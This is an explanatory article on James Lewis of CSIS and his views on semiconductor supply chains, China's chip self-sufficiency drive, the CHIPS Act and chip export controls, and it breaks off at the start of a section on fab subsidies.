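# James Lewis and CSIS on Semiconductor Policy, the CHIPS Act and Chip Export Controls

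## Background: how chips are made, and who James Lewis is

James Andrew Lewis is an American technology analyst and former diplomat who for more than two decades ran the technology program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. From 2019 he wrote a series of papers on computer chips. China was spending heavily to end its dependence on foreign chips, and Lewis considered this a security problem because he expected Beijing to use a dominant position for military and intelligence purposes as well as commercial ones. He wanted the United States to subsidise chip factories, as its competitors already did, but not to bring the whole industry home. He thought friendly countries should keep dividing the work among themselves, with a much smaller part for China. "The problem is China, not global production," he wrote in *Strengthening a Transnational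 Semiconductor Industry*, which CSIS published in June 2022.

American policy on chips and China is still in dispute. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict China's remote access to advanced compute, the computing power that AI systems run on, and CSIS experts discussed its effects in Kurland's *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (2026). Two months earlier, also at CSIS, Wessner argued in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026) that chip controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. Lewis had come to a harsher view. In *H200 a perspective on export control failures*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) named after an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, he predicted that chip controls would leave China with a stronger AI and chip industry. He is thus a critic of the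 AI chip controls, although he supported slowing China's chipmaking by withholding the machines it needs.

### How a chip is made

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries microscopic switches, called transistors, wired together into circuits. The most advanced chips hold billions of transistors. Making a chip starts with design. Engineers decide what the chip must do and lay out its circuits, using specialised software (electronic design automation, or EDA) and often ready-made blocks of circuitry licensed from other firms. The finished design is a set of patterns, one for each layer of the chip.

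A factory, called a fab, then builds those layers on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive material, and a photolithography machine projects the pattern for one layer onto it. Other machines etch material away, deposit new material, or change how the silicon conducts electricity where the pattern marks. The fab repeats this cycle many times, until the wafer holds a large batch of chips. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023), an American research centre, calls this the world's most technologically demanding production process. Finally, machines test the chips, cut the wafer apart and package each good chip in a case that protects it and connects it to a circuit board.

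Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, describe chipmaking equipment as the primary and most complex input into building a chip factory, or fab. They also counted the companies that had or planned the capacity to make each generation of chips as transistors shrank. The industry labels these generations in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones. As of 2019, nineteen companies headquartered in China had or planned capacity at the 180-nanometre generation of 1999 or below, but only one did at the 16-nanometre generation of 2014. South Korea had four such companies at 180 nanometres and one at 7.

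Different countries lead at different steps. The American shares below come from Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025), which reports figures from the Boston Consulting Group, the International Institute for Strategic Studies and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body of American chip companies. Most of the names in the last column come from Lewis.

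| Step | US share | Other leading places |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | 51% | European Union (10%) |
| Design software and licensed circuit designs | 68% | Britain, through the company Arm |
| Chipmaking equipment | 47% | Japan; the Netherlands, through the company ASML |
| Fabrication | 10% | Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Singapore, China |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 3% | East Asia, including China |

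Lewis's estimate for equipment was close to this. In *Risks in the Semiconductor Manufacturing and Advanced Packaging Supply Chain*, a comment he sent to the Commerce Department in 2021, he put the US share of the market at about half and Japan's at a quarter, with ASML and others supplying the rest. He called equipment a chokepoint, meaning that so few suppliers control it that refusing to sell stops or slows the buyer. All the main suppliers are from the United States or allied countries, and much of his later argument depends on this.

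The United States is weak in fabrication. Lewis wrote in 2022 that Asian companies made 75 percent of the world's chips and that Taiwan dominated production of the most advanced ones. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has since mapped fabs around the world and found their capacity concentrated in five economies.

### Why companies split design from manufacture

Some companies, including Intel, Samsung and Texas Instruments, both design and make chips. Many others are fabless, meaning they design and sell chips but pay another company, called a foundry, to make them. They do this mostly because a chip factory, or fab, is so expensive. In 2022, Lewis put the cost of a leading-edge fab at more than $12 billion and estimated that new capacity took three to four years to bring into operation. Few designers sell enough chips to keep such a plant busy, but a foundry can fill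 it with orders from many customers. The foundry also pays to re-equip for each new generation of chips, while the designer spends its money on engineers.

The arrangement has made the industry very dependent on one company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC had about half of the foundry market when Lewis wrote his 2022 report. By the second quarter of 2026 its share was a record 72.5 percent, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The two figures may not cover exactly the same companies, but that alone would not explain so large a gap. Demand for AI processors is part of the cause. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) links that quarter's growth to tight supply of the advanced processes needed to make them. SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry,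 was closing in on Samsung, according to the same release.

The split also explains why two very different figures for American strength circulate. Lewis pointed out in 2021 that American companies had 45 percent of world chip sales, although the country had only 10 percent of the fabs. (He gave the fab share as about 11 percent in one 2022 text and 12 percent in another.) When a Californian company designs a chip and a Taiwanese foundry makes it, the chip adds to American sales and to Taiwanese production. Lewis thought the fab figure was misleading when people quoted it alone, and it is misleading as a measure of commercial health. But it is the better guide to what would happen if China blockaded Taiwan. Lewis accepted this, writing that reliance on Taiwanese factories had made commercial sense but no longer made strategic sense. His 2021 comment calls the Taiwanese manufacturers "fabless"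 companies, but the usual word is foundries.

### What an export licence does

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a foreign buyer. Wolf, Kilcrease and Helder (2022) define export controls as rules on moving goods, software and technology to particular destinations, users and uses, for reasons of national security and foreign policy. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Khan (2020), in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, a paper for the Georgetown University research centre CSET, separates controls that list technologies from controls that name forbidden uses and customers. Under both kinds, exporters must apply for a licence. BIS sets the technical thresholds (how powerful a chip, how precise a machine),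 decides which buyers face special restrictions, and approves or refuses each application. Some goods made abroad also need an American licence because their makers used certain American technology or software, as the legal news service JD Supra (2020) explained when the department amended this requirement, the Direct Product Rule, in May 2020. In 2021, Lewis advised letting less advanced chips go to China and blocking advanced technology, with BIS setting the thresholds for both.

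### Lewis's career and the CSIS program

Before joining CSIS, Lewis worked at the State and Commerce Departments, as a Foreign Service officer and then in the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the federal civil service. *James Andrew Lewis*, a speaker's biography from the Vail Symposium, also lists military assignments advising US Southern Command during the 1989 invasion of Panama and Central Command during the build-up to the Gulf War. He helped write policy on encryption, commercial satellites and high-technology exports to China, and later advised United Nations expert groups on cybersecurity. He holds a doctorate from the University of Chicago.

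Lewis's work on the Wassenaar Arrangement is the part of his record most relevant to chips. Under this 1996 agreement, some forty governments keep common lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. Wassenaar has no licensing office, and each government grants or refuses licences under its own law. Accounts of Lewis's role vary. CSIS's profile *James Andrew Lewis* credits him with helping to create the arrangement, while CSIS (2023), a press release, says only that he took part in the negotiations. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *James Lewis* is the most specific, saying that he led the first American delegation to the arrangement's Experts Group. Lawfare's *James Andrew Lewis* also says he led the delegation. These accounts don't conflict, but their agreement is weak confirmation because speakers usually supply such biographies themselves.

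He has since concluded that Wassenaar needs a successor, and argued for one in a 2024 collection of CSIS essays. In March 2026 the trade publication Export Compliance Daily reported, in an article that cited Lewis, that the head of BIS wanted to limit American participation in the arrangement.

Lewis directed CSIS's technology program from 2002, and its name changed during that time. The agenda for a February 2019 event, CSIS's *China's Pursuit of Semiconductor Independence* (2019), lists him as director of the Technology Policy Program, but by 2021 he was signing his work as director of the Strategic Technologies Program. CSIS used the newer name for the whole period when it announced in 2023 that he had led the "Strategic Technologies Program" since 2002. In April 2022 the program gained an AI Governance Project under Gregory C. Allen, who came from the Defense Department's AI centre (CSIS,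 2022). Two years later CSIS combined several of its programs in a new Economic Security and Technology Department.

Lewis's directorship ended in January 2025. On 21 January, CSIS (2025) named Matt Pearl, previously director for emerging technologies at the National Security Council, to succeed him. Pearl still leads the program, with Lauryn Williams as deputy director, according to CSIS's *Resident Experts and Staff*. Lewis is now a non-resident senior adviser to the department. RUSI, a British defence think tank, also lists him as a Distinguished Fellow at CEPA (*James A. Lewis*).

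### His writings on chips, and who paid for them

Lewis's main texts on the subject, in order, are these:

- January 2019: *China's Pursuit of Semiconductor Independence*, a report on China's plan to make its own chips.
- September 2019: *Emerging Technologies and Managing the Risk of Tech Transfer to China*, a report in favour of gradual, flexible limits on technology transfer.
- May 2020: a CSIS report on semiconductor exports to China.
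- 2021: *Risks in the Semiconductor Manufacturing and Advanced Packaging Supply Chain*, the comment to the Commerce Department.
- June 2022: *Strengthening a Transnational Semiconductor Industry*, the case for an allied supply chain.
- 2022, before Congress's August recess: *Semiconductors and Security*, a commentary urging Congress to pass the CHIPS Act, the law that subsidises American fabs.
- Probably 2023: *The End of Export Controls*, a commentary in favour of selling China chips but not the means of making them.

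The last item appears to date from 2023, an inference from its contents. Lewis mentions American work with Japan and the Netherlands to block equipment exports, an agreement that the online magazine War on the Rocks dates to late January 2023. His author's note still calls him director of the program, so he wrote the piece before Pearl replaced him in January 2025. He also treats Huawei's plan to put Chinese-made 5G chips in its phones as news, which suggests 2023.

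Industry helped fund the first report, which is part of the CSIS China Innovation Policy Series. CSIS acknowledges support for the series from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US Chamber of Commerce, Microsoft, the General Electric Foundation, the Japan External Trade Organization (a Japanese government agency) and the Smith Richardson Foundation. Jimmy Goodrich, a vice president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, also spoke at the report's launch. CSIS says the September 2019 and June 2022 reports had only general support and no direct sponsorship.

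Chip companies gain from factory subsidies and from open sales to China, and Lewis came to recommend both, so readers have reason to ask who the sponsors were. The names do not show that anyone paid for a conclusion. CSIS describes even the 2019 money as general support and gives no amounts. Lewis also did not always take the industry's side. He wanted tighter limits on sales of chipmaking equipment to China, though he conceded that the lost revenue would be "painful" for American suppliers. That is some evidence of independence, but equipment makers and chip sellers are mostly different companies with different interests.

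The statement in the June 2022 report rules out a sponsor for that report, but chip companies could still have been among CSIS's donors that year, because general support is money given to an institution and not to a particular study. CSIS takes no institutional positions on policy, and its notices on the 2021 and 2022 texts attribute every view in them to Lewis alone. His colleagues were free to make different recommendations.

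## China's plan to make its own chips

CSIS published Lewis's first report on chips, *Learning the Superior Techniques of the Barbarians: China's Pursuit of Semiconductor Independence*, in January 2019. The title recalls nineteenth-century Chinese reformers who hoped to adopt Western technology without Western political ideas. Lewis wrote that only 16 percent of the chips China used were made there, half by Chinese firms and half by foreign companies with fabs in the country. Beijing wanted to raise the domestic share to 40 percent by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025, and planned to invest $118 billion over five years, about half of it from provincial and city governments. Lewis doubted that this spending would make China's chip supply independent, but thought it could damage the chip industry elsewhere even if the plan failed.

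China's leaders had security reasons for wanting their own chips. They suspected that Western chips contained backdoors, meaning deliberate flaws that a foreign government could exploit for spying or in war. In 2016 President Xi Jinping called foreign control of core technology "our greatest hidden danger".

### The plan and its targets

Made in China 2025 is an industrial plan from 2015 that covers ten sectors, including ships, electric vehicles, medical devices and information technology, which includes chips. The government already had a separate chip policy from 2014, when it issued guidelines for the industry and set up a national investment fund, often called the Big Fund.

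The 70 percent target is less firm than most accounts suggest. *Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025), a staff paper for a US congressional commission on China, says the plan sets 70 percent as a goal for basic components and materials across the whole economy. A technical roadmap, which Beijing calls non-binding, only projects how the chip market might grow, and the commission's staff inferred a 50 percent goal for 2020 from it. Alice Li (2026), in *Where has China's push for chip self-reliance taken it*, instead attributes the 70 percent target to the five-year plan for 2020–25.

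Lewis had advised readers not to take the plan too seriously, writing that China produces economic plans all the time and that "what counts is not the plan but the money." China invested more slowly than he expected. His figure of $118 billion over five years works out at almost $24 billion a year, while Blaugher and colleagues put state-led chip investment at a little over $150 billion for the decade to 2024, or about $15 billion a year. The two totals may not cover the same spending. A third round of the Big Fund, worth $47.5 billion, closed in 2024.

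### Why Lewis thought money would not be enough

Even $24 billion a year is less than it sounds in an industry where Intel alone was spending more than $13 billion a year on research and development. But Lewis thought China's main obstacle was a lack of experience and know-how, not access to equipment. China had already spent billions on chips in earlier decades with little success.

Lewis also expected waste. When officials decide where investment goes, they override the market signals that would steer it to productive firms, and easy credit keeps weak firms in business. In earlier rounds, cities and provinces had funded chip companies that closed within a few years. Finally, he argued that a national industry would always be second-best, because the leading companies buy the best designs, machines and materials from anywhere in the world, while a self-sufficient China would have to use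 the best Chinese versions.

He saw three routes that China could still take:

- It could draw technology from Taiwan.
- It could rely on fabless companies and foreign foundries such as TSMC, the model that Chinese companies preferred.
- The state could pay for fabs at home, which the government preferred and Lewis called expensive and risky.

Lewis feared that overinvestment would do harm even if none of these routes worked. Subsidised Chinese companies can keep selling at a loss, which takes revenue that foreign competitors use to fund research, so innovation slows for everyone. *Moore's Law Under Attack* (2021), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, later made the same argument at length.

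Lewis recommended countering Chinese investment in the short term with tighter regulation and more counterespionage. He also wanted the United States to spend more on basic science and to work with its allies to press China over subsidies and trade barriers. He did not yet propose subsidies for American fabs.

### The record of earlier plans

Later in 2019 John VerWey, an analyst at the US International Trade Commission, reached a similar conclusion by studying China's earlier plans. The first of his two papers, *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy: Past and Present*, starts in 1956. By 1965 China's chip research was well ahead of Taiwan's and South Korea's, but state laboratories did the research and separate state factories did the manufacturing, so the two exchanged little. The Cultural Revolution then interrupted the work. By 1985 state factories had imported 24 second-hand production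 lines, but only one factory met its targets.

In the 1990s, China tried partnering with foreign companies on two projects. Project 908 took eight years to go from idea to production, by which time its chips were out of date. Project 909 started on time because its Japanese partner, NEC, copied an existing plant and staffed it mainly with Japanese engineers. Chinese engineers therefore learned little, and the venture lost 700 million yuan in 2002 when memory prices fell.

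In his second paper, *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy: Prospects for Future Success* (2019), VerWey blamed badly allocated money and a shortage of skilled people. Skilled people have what Lewis called know-how. Engineers learn which settings and sequences work by making chips, and they use that experience on the next generation. A country with few experienced engineers has to start again each time. China was trying to fix the shortage by hiring, which was Lewis's first route. It had attracted more than 1,300 senior engineers from Taiwan since 2014 with large pay rises and subsidised flats.

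VerWey judged that SMIC, China's most advanced foundry, was building fabs five to six years behind the leading edge, with a tenth of TSMC's volume. A table in the same paper puts China only one to two years behind in 2018, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that SMIC's best process was one TSMC had introduced in 2011. He thought the current plan had a better chance than any before it because it had clearer goals and more money, but he still concluded that it would not produce an industry able to compete in advanced chips at large volumes.

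### How self-sufficient is China?

The answer depends heavily on what one counts. IC Insights' *Can We Believe The Hype About China's Domestic IC Production Plans* (2019), from a market research firm, gives the numbers for 2018. Buyers in China bought $155.1 billion of chips that year, and fabs in China made $24.0 billion:

24.0 ÷ 155.1 = 15.5 percent

This is close to Lewis's 16 percent. But the $24.0 billion includes the Chinese fabs of TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel. Companies with headquarters in China made only $6.5 billion:

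6.5 ÷ 155.1 = 4.2 percent

Chinese companies thus made 27 percent of the chips produced in China, not the half that Lewis had stated. His figure would give them about 8 percent of the market, nearly double the IC Insights figure. Part of the difference could come from how foundry work is valued. Foundry output made up $5.5 billion of the $6.5 billion, and the designers who order those chips resell them at a higher price. But even doubling the value of the foundry output would raise the Chinese companies' share of production only to about 41 percent. Lewis's estimate was probably too high, and China's position weaker than he described.

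The market figure has its own complication. It covers all chips sold into China, including those that leave again inside exported phones and computers.

Later estimates differ just as much. Alice Li reports one from Goldman Sachs that counts domestic suppliers' sales. All About Industries' *Self-Sufficient China Aims to Meet 80% of Its Own Chip Needs* gives a much higher figure for the same year. Tom's Hardware's *Goals of 'Made in China 2025' Are Unachievable* has the highest, from Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and deputy chairman of China's chip industry association. His figure probably includes chips that Chinese companies design but foreign foundries make.

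| What the estimate counts | Year | Share of China's chip demand |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made in China by any company (IC Insights) | 2018 | 15.5% |
| Chips made in China by Chinese companies (IC Insights) | 2018 | 4.2% |
| Self-sufficiency rate (Blaugher and colleagues) | 2020 | 16.6% |
| "Domestically produced" chips, by value (Tom's Hardware) | 2022 | 41.4% |
| Sales by domestic suppliers, by value (Alice Li) | 2024 | about 14% |
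| Self-sufficiency rate (All About Industries) | 2024 | about 33% |
| Chips from local manufacturers, projected (Blaugher and colleagues) | end of 2025 | about 30% |

These rows do not form a series, so they don't show a trend. China fell far short of 70 percent on every measure, as Wei had predicted, so Lewis was right about the target.

China's progress looks greater when measured by output. Chinese factories made 484 billion chips in 2025, up from 109 billion in 2015, according to *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade* (Wang, 2026). That total counts a cheap power controller and an AI processor as one chip each. Demand also rose, which holds the percentages down. The Hoover Institution's *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism* describes the same pattern in earlier decades, when production grew but the trade deficit in chips still widened.

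Thirteen Chinese chip executives now aim for 80 percent self-sufficiency in chips by 2030, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026), while Goldman Sachs expects about 37 percent. In September 2026 the government put chips first among the basic industries in its new plan for electronics manufacturing, Chi reported in the state newspaper Global Times (*China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan*, 2026).

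### What SMIC and Huawei can now make

In 2019 Lewis wrote that China could not make advanced chips. It now makes some, by a laborious method. The best photolithography machines print with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Only ASML sells them, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. SMIC therefore uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose longer wavelength cannot print such fine lines in a single exposure. To form the thin silicon ridges of its transistors, SMIC starts from a pattern with lines 128 nanometres apart. It then deposits and etches material along the edges of the lines, and does this twice, which turns each line into four and reduces the spacing to 32 nanometres. The extra steps add cost and leave less room for error.

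In June 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a teardown of the Kirin 9030, a phone processor that Huawei designs and SMIC makes with its newest process, N+3. Huxiu's *SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (2026), a summary on a Chinese business site, puts N+3's density at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's N6 process, a refinement of the 7-nanometre technology that TSMC had in volume production by 2018, has 107.7 million. James's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (2026) reports that N+3 is 38 percent less dense than Intel's newer 18A process.

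The bigger gap is in energy use. A low-power core in an Apple chip does integer arithmetic 20 percent faster than the Kirin's main core while drawing 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for the Kirin core. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) and *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (Shilov, 2026) both report that density has improved but efficiency remains weak.

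SMIC is therefore still roughly as far behind TSMC as VerWey found it in 2019. It has kept pace with a fast-moving industry, which earlier Chinese plans failed to do. The Kirin fits Lewis's prediction that a national industry would be second-best. His point about know-how has held up less well, because SMIC has learned to do with DUV machines what its competitors do with EUV, and has licensed its two latest processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry. But a teardown can't show how many of the chips work or what they cost. Blaugher and colleagues thought that SMIC's earlier 7-nanometre process yielded too few working chips to meet Chinese demand.

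Huawei is also trying to improve its chips without printing finer circuits. Its next Kirin processor will be the first to use a design called LogicFolding, according to *Huawei's new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says* (Deng, 2026). The design splits circuits into blocks and stacks them, so signals travel shorter distances.

### Memory chips

The sceptics of 2019 were most clearly wrong about memory chips. VerWey noted that no Chinese-owned memory company had reached commercial production. IC Insights doubted that China could build a competitive memory industry even within ten years. It pointed out that CXMT, the new Chinese maker of working memory (DRAM), was investing about $1.5 billion a year, while the three market leaders together invested $46.2 billion.

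CXMT presented its first chips of the current DDR5 generation in November 2025. SemiAnalysis found the company's memory inside Huawei's flagship phone. In August 2026 DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, reported in a headline that CXMT's DDR5 was within 1 percent of SK Hynix's on a benchmark. The company is further behind in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked kind that AI processors need. It planned to start mass-producing HBM3 in the first half of 2026, when SK Hynix had already moved on to HBM4.

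VerWey's own paper helps explain the difference. Memory fabs make huge numbers of identical chips in short production cycles, so engineers find and correct mistakes sooner. If know-how comes from practice, a newcomer should gain it fastest by making memory chips.

### Lithography machines

Lewis considered equipment a smaller obstacle than know-how, but it is now the larger one. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, locates the remaining gap in lithography, precision measurement and the most advanced processes. Lewis may have been right about 2019, when Chinese fabs could buy most of the machines they wanted. VerWey mentions that SMIC had recently bought an EUV machine from the Netherlands. By 2021, Lewis was calling equipment a chokepoint.

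China is now trying to build chipmaking machines itself. *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported in July 2026, citing an unnamed source, that Shanghai Aishengna had begun mass production of an advanced DUV machine. The plan is to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, according to *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (James, 2026). Chiu (2026) considers the new machines not yet ready for production, and writes in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* that China relies on 343 DUV machines for its advanced chipmaking. If the new machines work, two years of planned output would add about 7 percent to that stock.

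Another Shanghai company, SMEE, says that more than 90 percent of the key components in its lithography systems are Chinese, as DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reported in November. Using Chinese parts does not allow a machine to print finer lines, however. In materials, Chinese suppliers hold less than 1 percent of the market for the light-sensitive coating that advanced DUV machines need, according to James's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026).

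China also has a prototype EUV machine. Alice Li, citing Reuters, writes that former ASML engineers built it in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, partly with components from old ASML machines, and that the government wants it to produce working chips by 2028. Blaugher and colleagues think American export controls probably delayed China's effort to make its own chips, but Hale (2026) reports the opposite finding in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*.

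### Waste and overcapacity

Lewis's prediction of waste is the hardest to judge. China spent a great deal and missed its targets, but its foundries do not look like failing state projects. SMIC had record revenue of $9.3 billion in 2025 and Hua Hong was running at 106 percent of capacity, according to the German broadcaster DW. Hsiao found the foundries full, profitable and able to raise prices in the first half of 2026, at least for chips made with older processes. Much of their business comes from Chinese customers, and *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Levi Li, 2026) links the industry's profits to the AI boom. Strong results under these conditions do not prove that the companies could win customers abroad in a normal year.

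The fear of overinvestment has partly come true. China's share of the world's capacity for older logic chips rose from 19 percent in 2015 to 33 percent in 2023, and Blaugher and colleagues calculate that this capacity grew more than four times as fast as world demand. They see signs that surplus output is already undercutting foreign producers in some segments. Chuang (2026) reported in November, in *China's tech self-sufficiency drive keeps overcapacity in place*, that Roy Chun Lee, a trade economist in Taipei, expects China to keep exporting its industrial surplus.

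Lewis's further claim, that lost revenue slows innovation, has much less support. The pressure falls on makers of older chips, while much of the most expensive research is done at companies such as TSMC, which has increased its share of the foundry market. Makers of car and industrial chips are more exposed, and some may well be spending less on research than they otherwise would.

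## The CHIPS Act: subsidies at home and production among allies

In his 2022 CSIS commentary *Semiconductors and Security*, Lewis went beyond his 2019 recommendations and urged Congress to subsidise American fabs. This position is somewhat at odds with his CSIS report from that June, *Strengthening a Transnational Semiconductor Industry*, which warns against trying to bring the whole industry to the United States.

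### The case for passing the Act

The House and Senate had each passed a bill with $52 billion for chips, according to CSIS's *The Pillars Necessary for a Strong Domestic Semiconductor Industry*, but they still had to agree on a single text. Lewis wanted them to finish before the August recess.

Lewis's argument starts from the decline in the US share of world fabrication capacity, which he attributed mainly to other governments paying companies to build fabs when Washington did not. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *NEW REPORT PROJECTS POSITIVE IMPACT OF CHIPS ACT, BUT CHALLENGES REMAIN* gives the share as 37 percent in 1990, 12 percent in 2020 and 10 percent in 2022. In his June report, Lewis calls missing subsidies only "one reason" for the decline, which is easier to defend. CSIS's *Sourcing Requirements and U.S. Technological Competitiveness* attributes the higher cost of American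 fabs to running costs and construction times as well as foreign subsidies.

Fabs take three years to build, and companies were already choosing sites for the next ones. If Congress waited until 2023, the companies would build where governments were offering money, and the United States would have to wait years for another investment cycle and pay more to catch up. Lewis thought the country might lose the industry altogether, as it had lost telecom manufacturing.

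He added that new fabs would help remedy the chip shortage of the time. This argument was weak because, as his own June report explains, the shortage would end before the fabs opened. By November, Brookings (2022) was describing the shortage argument as "ringing hollow" because demand for phone and computer chips had dropped.

Lewis then discussed the conditions in the House bill, which covered funding levels, trade, investment and labour. A company choosing a site compares offers. An American grant is worth less than a foreign grant of the same size if the American one carries obligations that cost money to meet and the foreign one requires only that the company build there. Lewis thought companies might accept such terms if only the United States were offering subsidies, but other countries were offering them too.

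Some legislators also wanted companies that took the subsidies to give up future investment in China. Lewis replied that the Cold War was a poor model, because the American and Chinese economies were closely connected and other countries would not join a boycott of low-risk business. Export controls already kept the most advanced machines out of China. A ban on investment would hand the Chinese market to foreign competitors and deprive American companies of revenue they could use to strengthen themselves.

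Lewis answered people who disliked subsidising wealthy companies by citing the Second World War, when the government built the factories it needed and then sold them to private owners after the war, often at nominal prices. This is a respectable precedent for spending public money on private industry. But the wartime government also bought what the factories made, whereas a subsidised chip fab has to find commercial customers.

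### Production among allies

The June report discusses where chips should come from if dependence on Taiwan is dangerous. Lewis thought the debate had confused two aims: relying less on China and Taiwan, and relying less on foreign suppliers in general. Only the first made sense to him. Intel had plants in Ireland, Costa Rica and Israel, and he found it hard to imagine any of those countries refusing to supply the United States.

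Lewis proposed an allied supply chain centered on the United States, Japan and the European Union that would also include South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Canada, Mexico and Australia. Companies would keep competing, while governments would cooperate on research, training, infrastructure and protecting intellectual property. The governments would also restrict China's access to chip technology. Lewis thought these restrictions might give the West "a decade at best". He expected the result to be two loosely connected supply chains selling to the same markets.

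The United States can rely on its partners' machines, designs and foundries, and China has no comparable partners. Self-sufficiency would waste that advantage. Copying every step at home would cost more and probably produce worse chips, for the same reason that Lewis expected China's national industry to be second-best.

His choice of core members is odd, though. *After the CHIPS Act*, a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment think tank in Washington, puts 67 percent of capacity for the most advanced logic chips (5 nanometres and below) in Taiwan and 31 percent in South Korea (Kannan and Feldgoise, 2022). Lewis's core thus had almost none of the production that worried Washington most. It was strong in design, materials and chipmaking equipment, so it made more sense as a group for controlling technology than as a replacement for Taiwan.

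Lewis also knew that allies compete for factories. He recalled that an earlier attempt to build a transatlantic defence industry ran into trouble because companies and governments on both sides protected their own interests. To avoid this, he proposed that governments spend on things every company could use. The CHIPS Act, however, mostly offered money to individual companies.

### National champions and packaging plants

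Lewis wrote that industrial policy needs generous public spending and a willingness to accept national champions, companies that a government favours as industry leaders. His example was the B-17 bomber, for which the US Army wrote a 17-page specification in the 1930s, held a competition and chose Boeing. But in the same report he rejected central direction, arguing that China's state programs had wasted billions on inefficient firms.

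These positions are partly compatible. A government can hold a competition, support the winner and relax antitrust rules without managing the company or trying to own every step of production. Lewis also preferred measures that lower costs for the whole industry, such as research funding, because subsidies to particular companies can weaken competition. But the government still has to choose a champion, and Lewis gave no rule for when to stop supporting one that was failing.

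Lewis urged Congress to fund fabs, but the June report advises allies to concentrate on packaging, testing and basic components such as capacitors "rather than on the more glamorous fabs". He pointed out that the United States cannot make digital goods without Chinese components, even if China cannot make them without American chips. He also thought Europe was too attracted to cutting-edge fabs. His recommendations would conflict less if the United States built fabs while Europe moved packaging from China to its lower-cost eastern members.

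The two texts still differ on packaging. The commentary says that testing and packaging in China pose no security threat and benefit from being near Chinese customers, while the June report says that moving them out of China would bring a security advantage. The June position is stronger if the purpose is to survive a cutoff, since a finished wafer is of little use until someone packages the chips.

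### What Congress passed

President Biden signed the CHIPS Act on August 9, 2022. It appropriated $52.7 billion, of which $39 billion was for manufacturing subsidies and $11 billion for research and workforce development. Another $2 billion went to a defence fund, $500 million to international work on technology security and $200 million to training. Companies could also claim a tax credit worth 25 percent of what they invested in fabs or in plants that make chipmaking equipment.

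Congress rejected Lewis's advice on China. Under the guardrails, a company that takes a grant may not materially expand chipmaking capacity in China for ten years, with limited exceptions. It also may not knowingly do joint research with certain foreign entities or license sensitive technology to them. If it breaks these terms, the Commerce Department can reclaim the whole grant with interest. But the guardrails are narrower than the ban Lewis attacked, because they do not restrict existing plants or ordinary chip sales.

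CSIS thought the guardrails might keep South Korean companies away. Samsung made 40 percent of its flash memory in Xi'an, China, and SK Hynix made roughly half its working memory in China. Both still accepted final awards in December 2024. The guardrails may have cost them money, but they did not send the investment to another country, which was the effect Lewis feared most.

The wider question of whether to attach conditions to the grants is less settled. Ben Schwartz, a former national security director of the office that awarded them, defends conditions in ChinaTalk's *The CHIPS Act and National Security*. He argues that a tax break lowers costs for a while, but companies then return to the cheapest location unless the agreement contains "hooks" that hold them to a more resilient supply chain. He also says that bargaining drew in more private money than a flat subsidy would have. Schwartz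 is defending his own office's work, but he identifies a gap in Lewis's argument. Lewis treated subsidies mainly as a way to match foreign offers, which would not stop a company from leaving later if another country offered more.

But the bargaining was slow, and the department did not announce its first final award until September 2024, more than two years after the Act became law. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) suggests that fewer criteria for applicants could speed up decisions, with some loss of accountability. Lewis had warned that conditions would reduce the value of a grant. He was more accurate about delay, since companies were choosing sites and schedules without knowing what they would receive.

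### Did Lewis influence the Act?

There is no direct evidence that Lewis shaped the CHIPS Act. In *Beyond Rhetoric*, Calidas and Li trace the law to Keith Krach, a State Department official in the first Trump administration, who worked with Senators John Cornyn and Mark Warner on the original CHIPS for America Act. That act created the grant program in January 2021 but provided no money. Calidas and Li credit Senators Chuck Schumer and Todd Young with leading the coalition that passed the funding in 2022.

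The timing also makes it less likely that Lewis played a large role. Congress had created the program, and both houses had settled on $52 billion, before he published either 2022 text. He tried to change the bills on two points, investment in China and conditions, but lost on the first and largely on the second. His commentary may have helped persuade someone to vote before the recess, but the outcome alone is not proof that it did. Others at CSIS also wrote about chip policy, and the *Pillars* report concentrated on how to organise a new national research centre for chips.

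### How much of a fab the subsidies pay for

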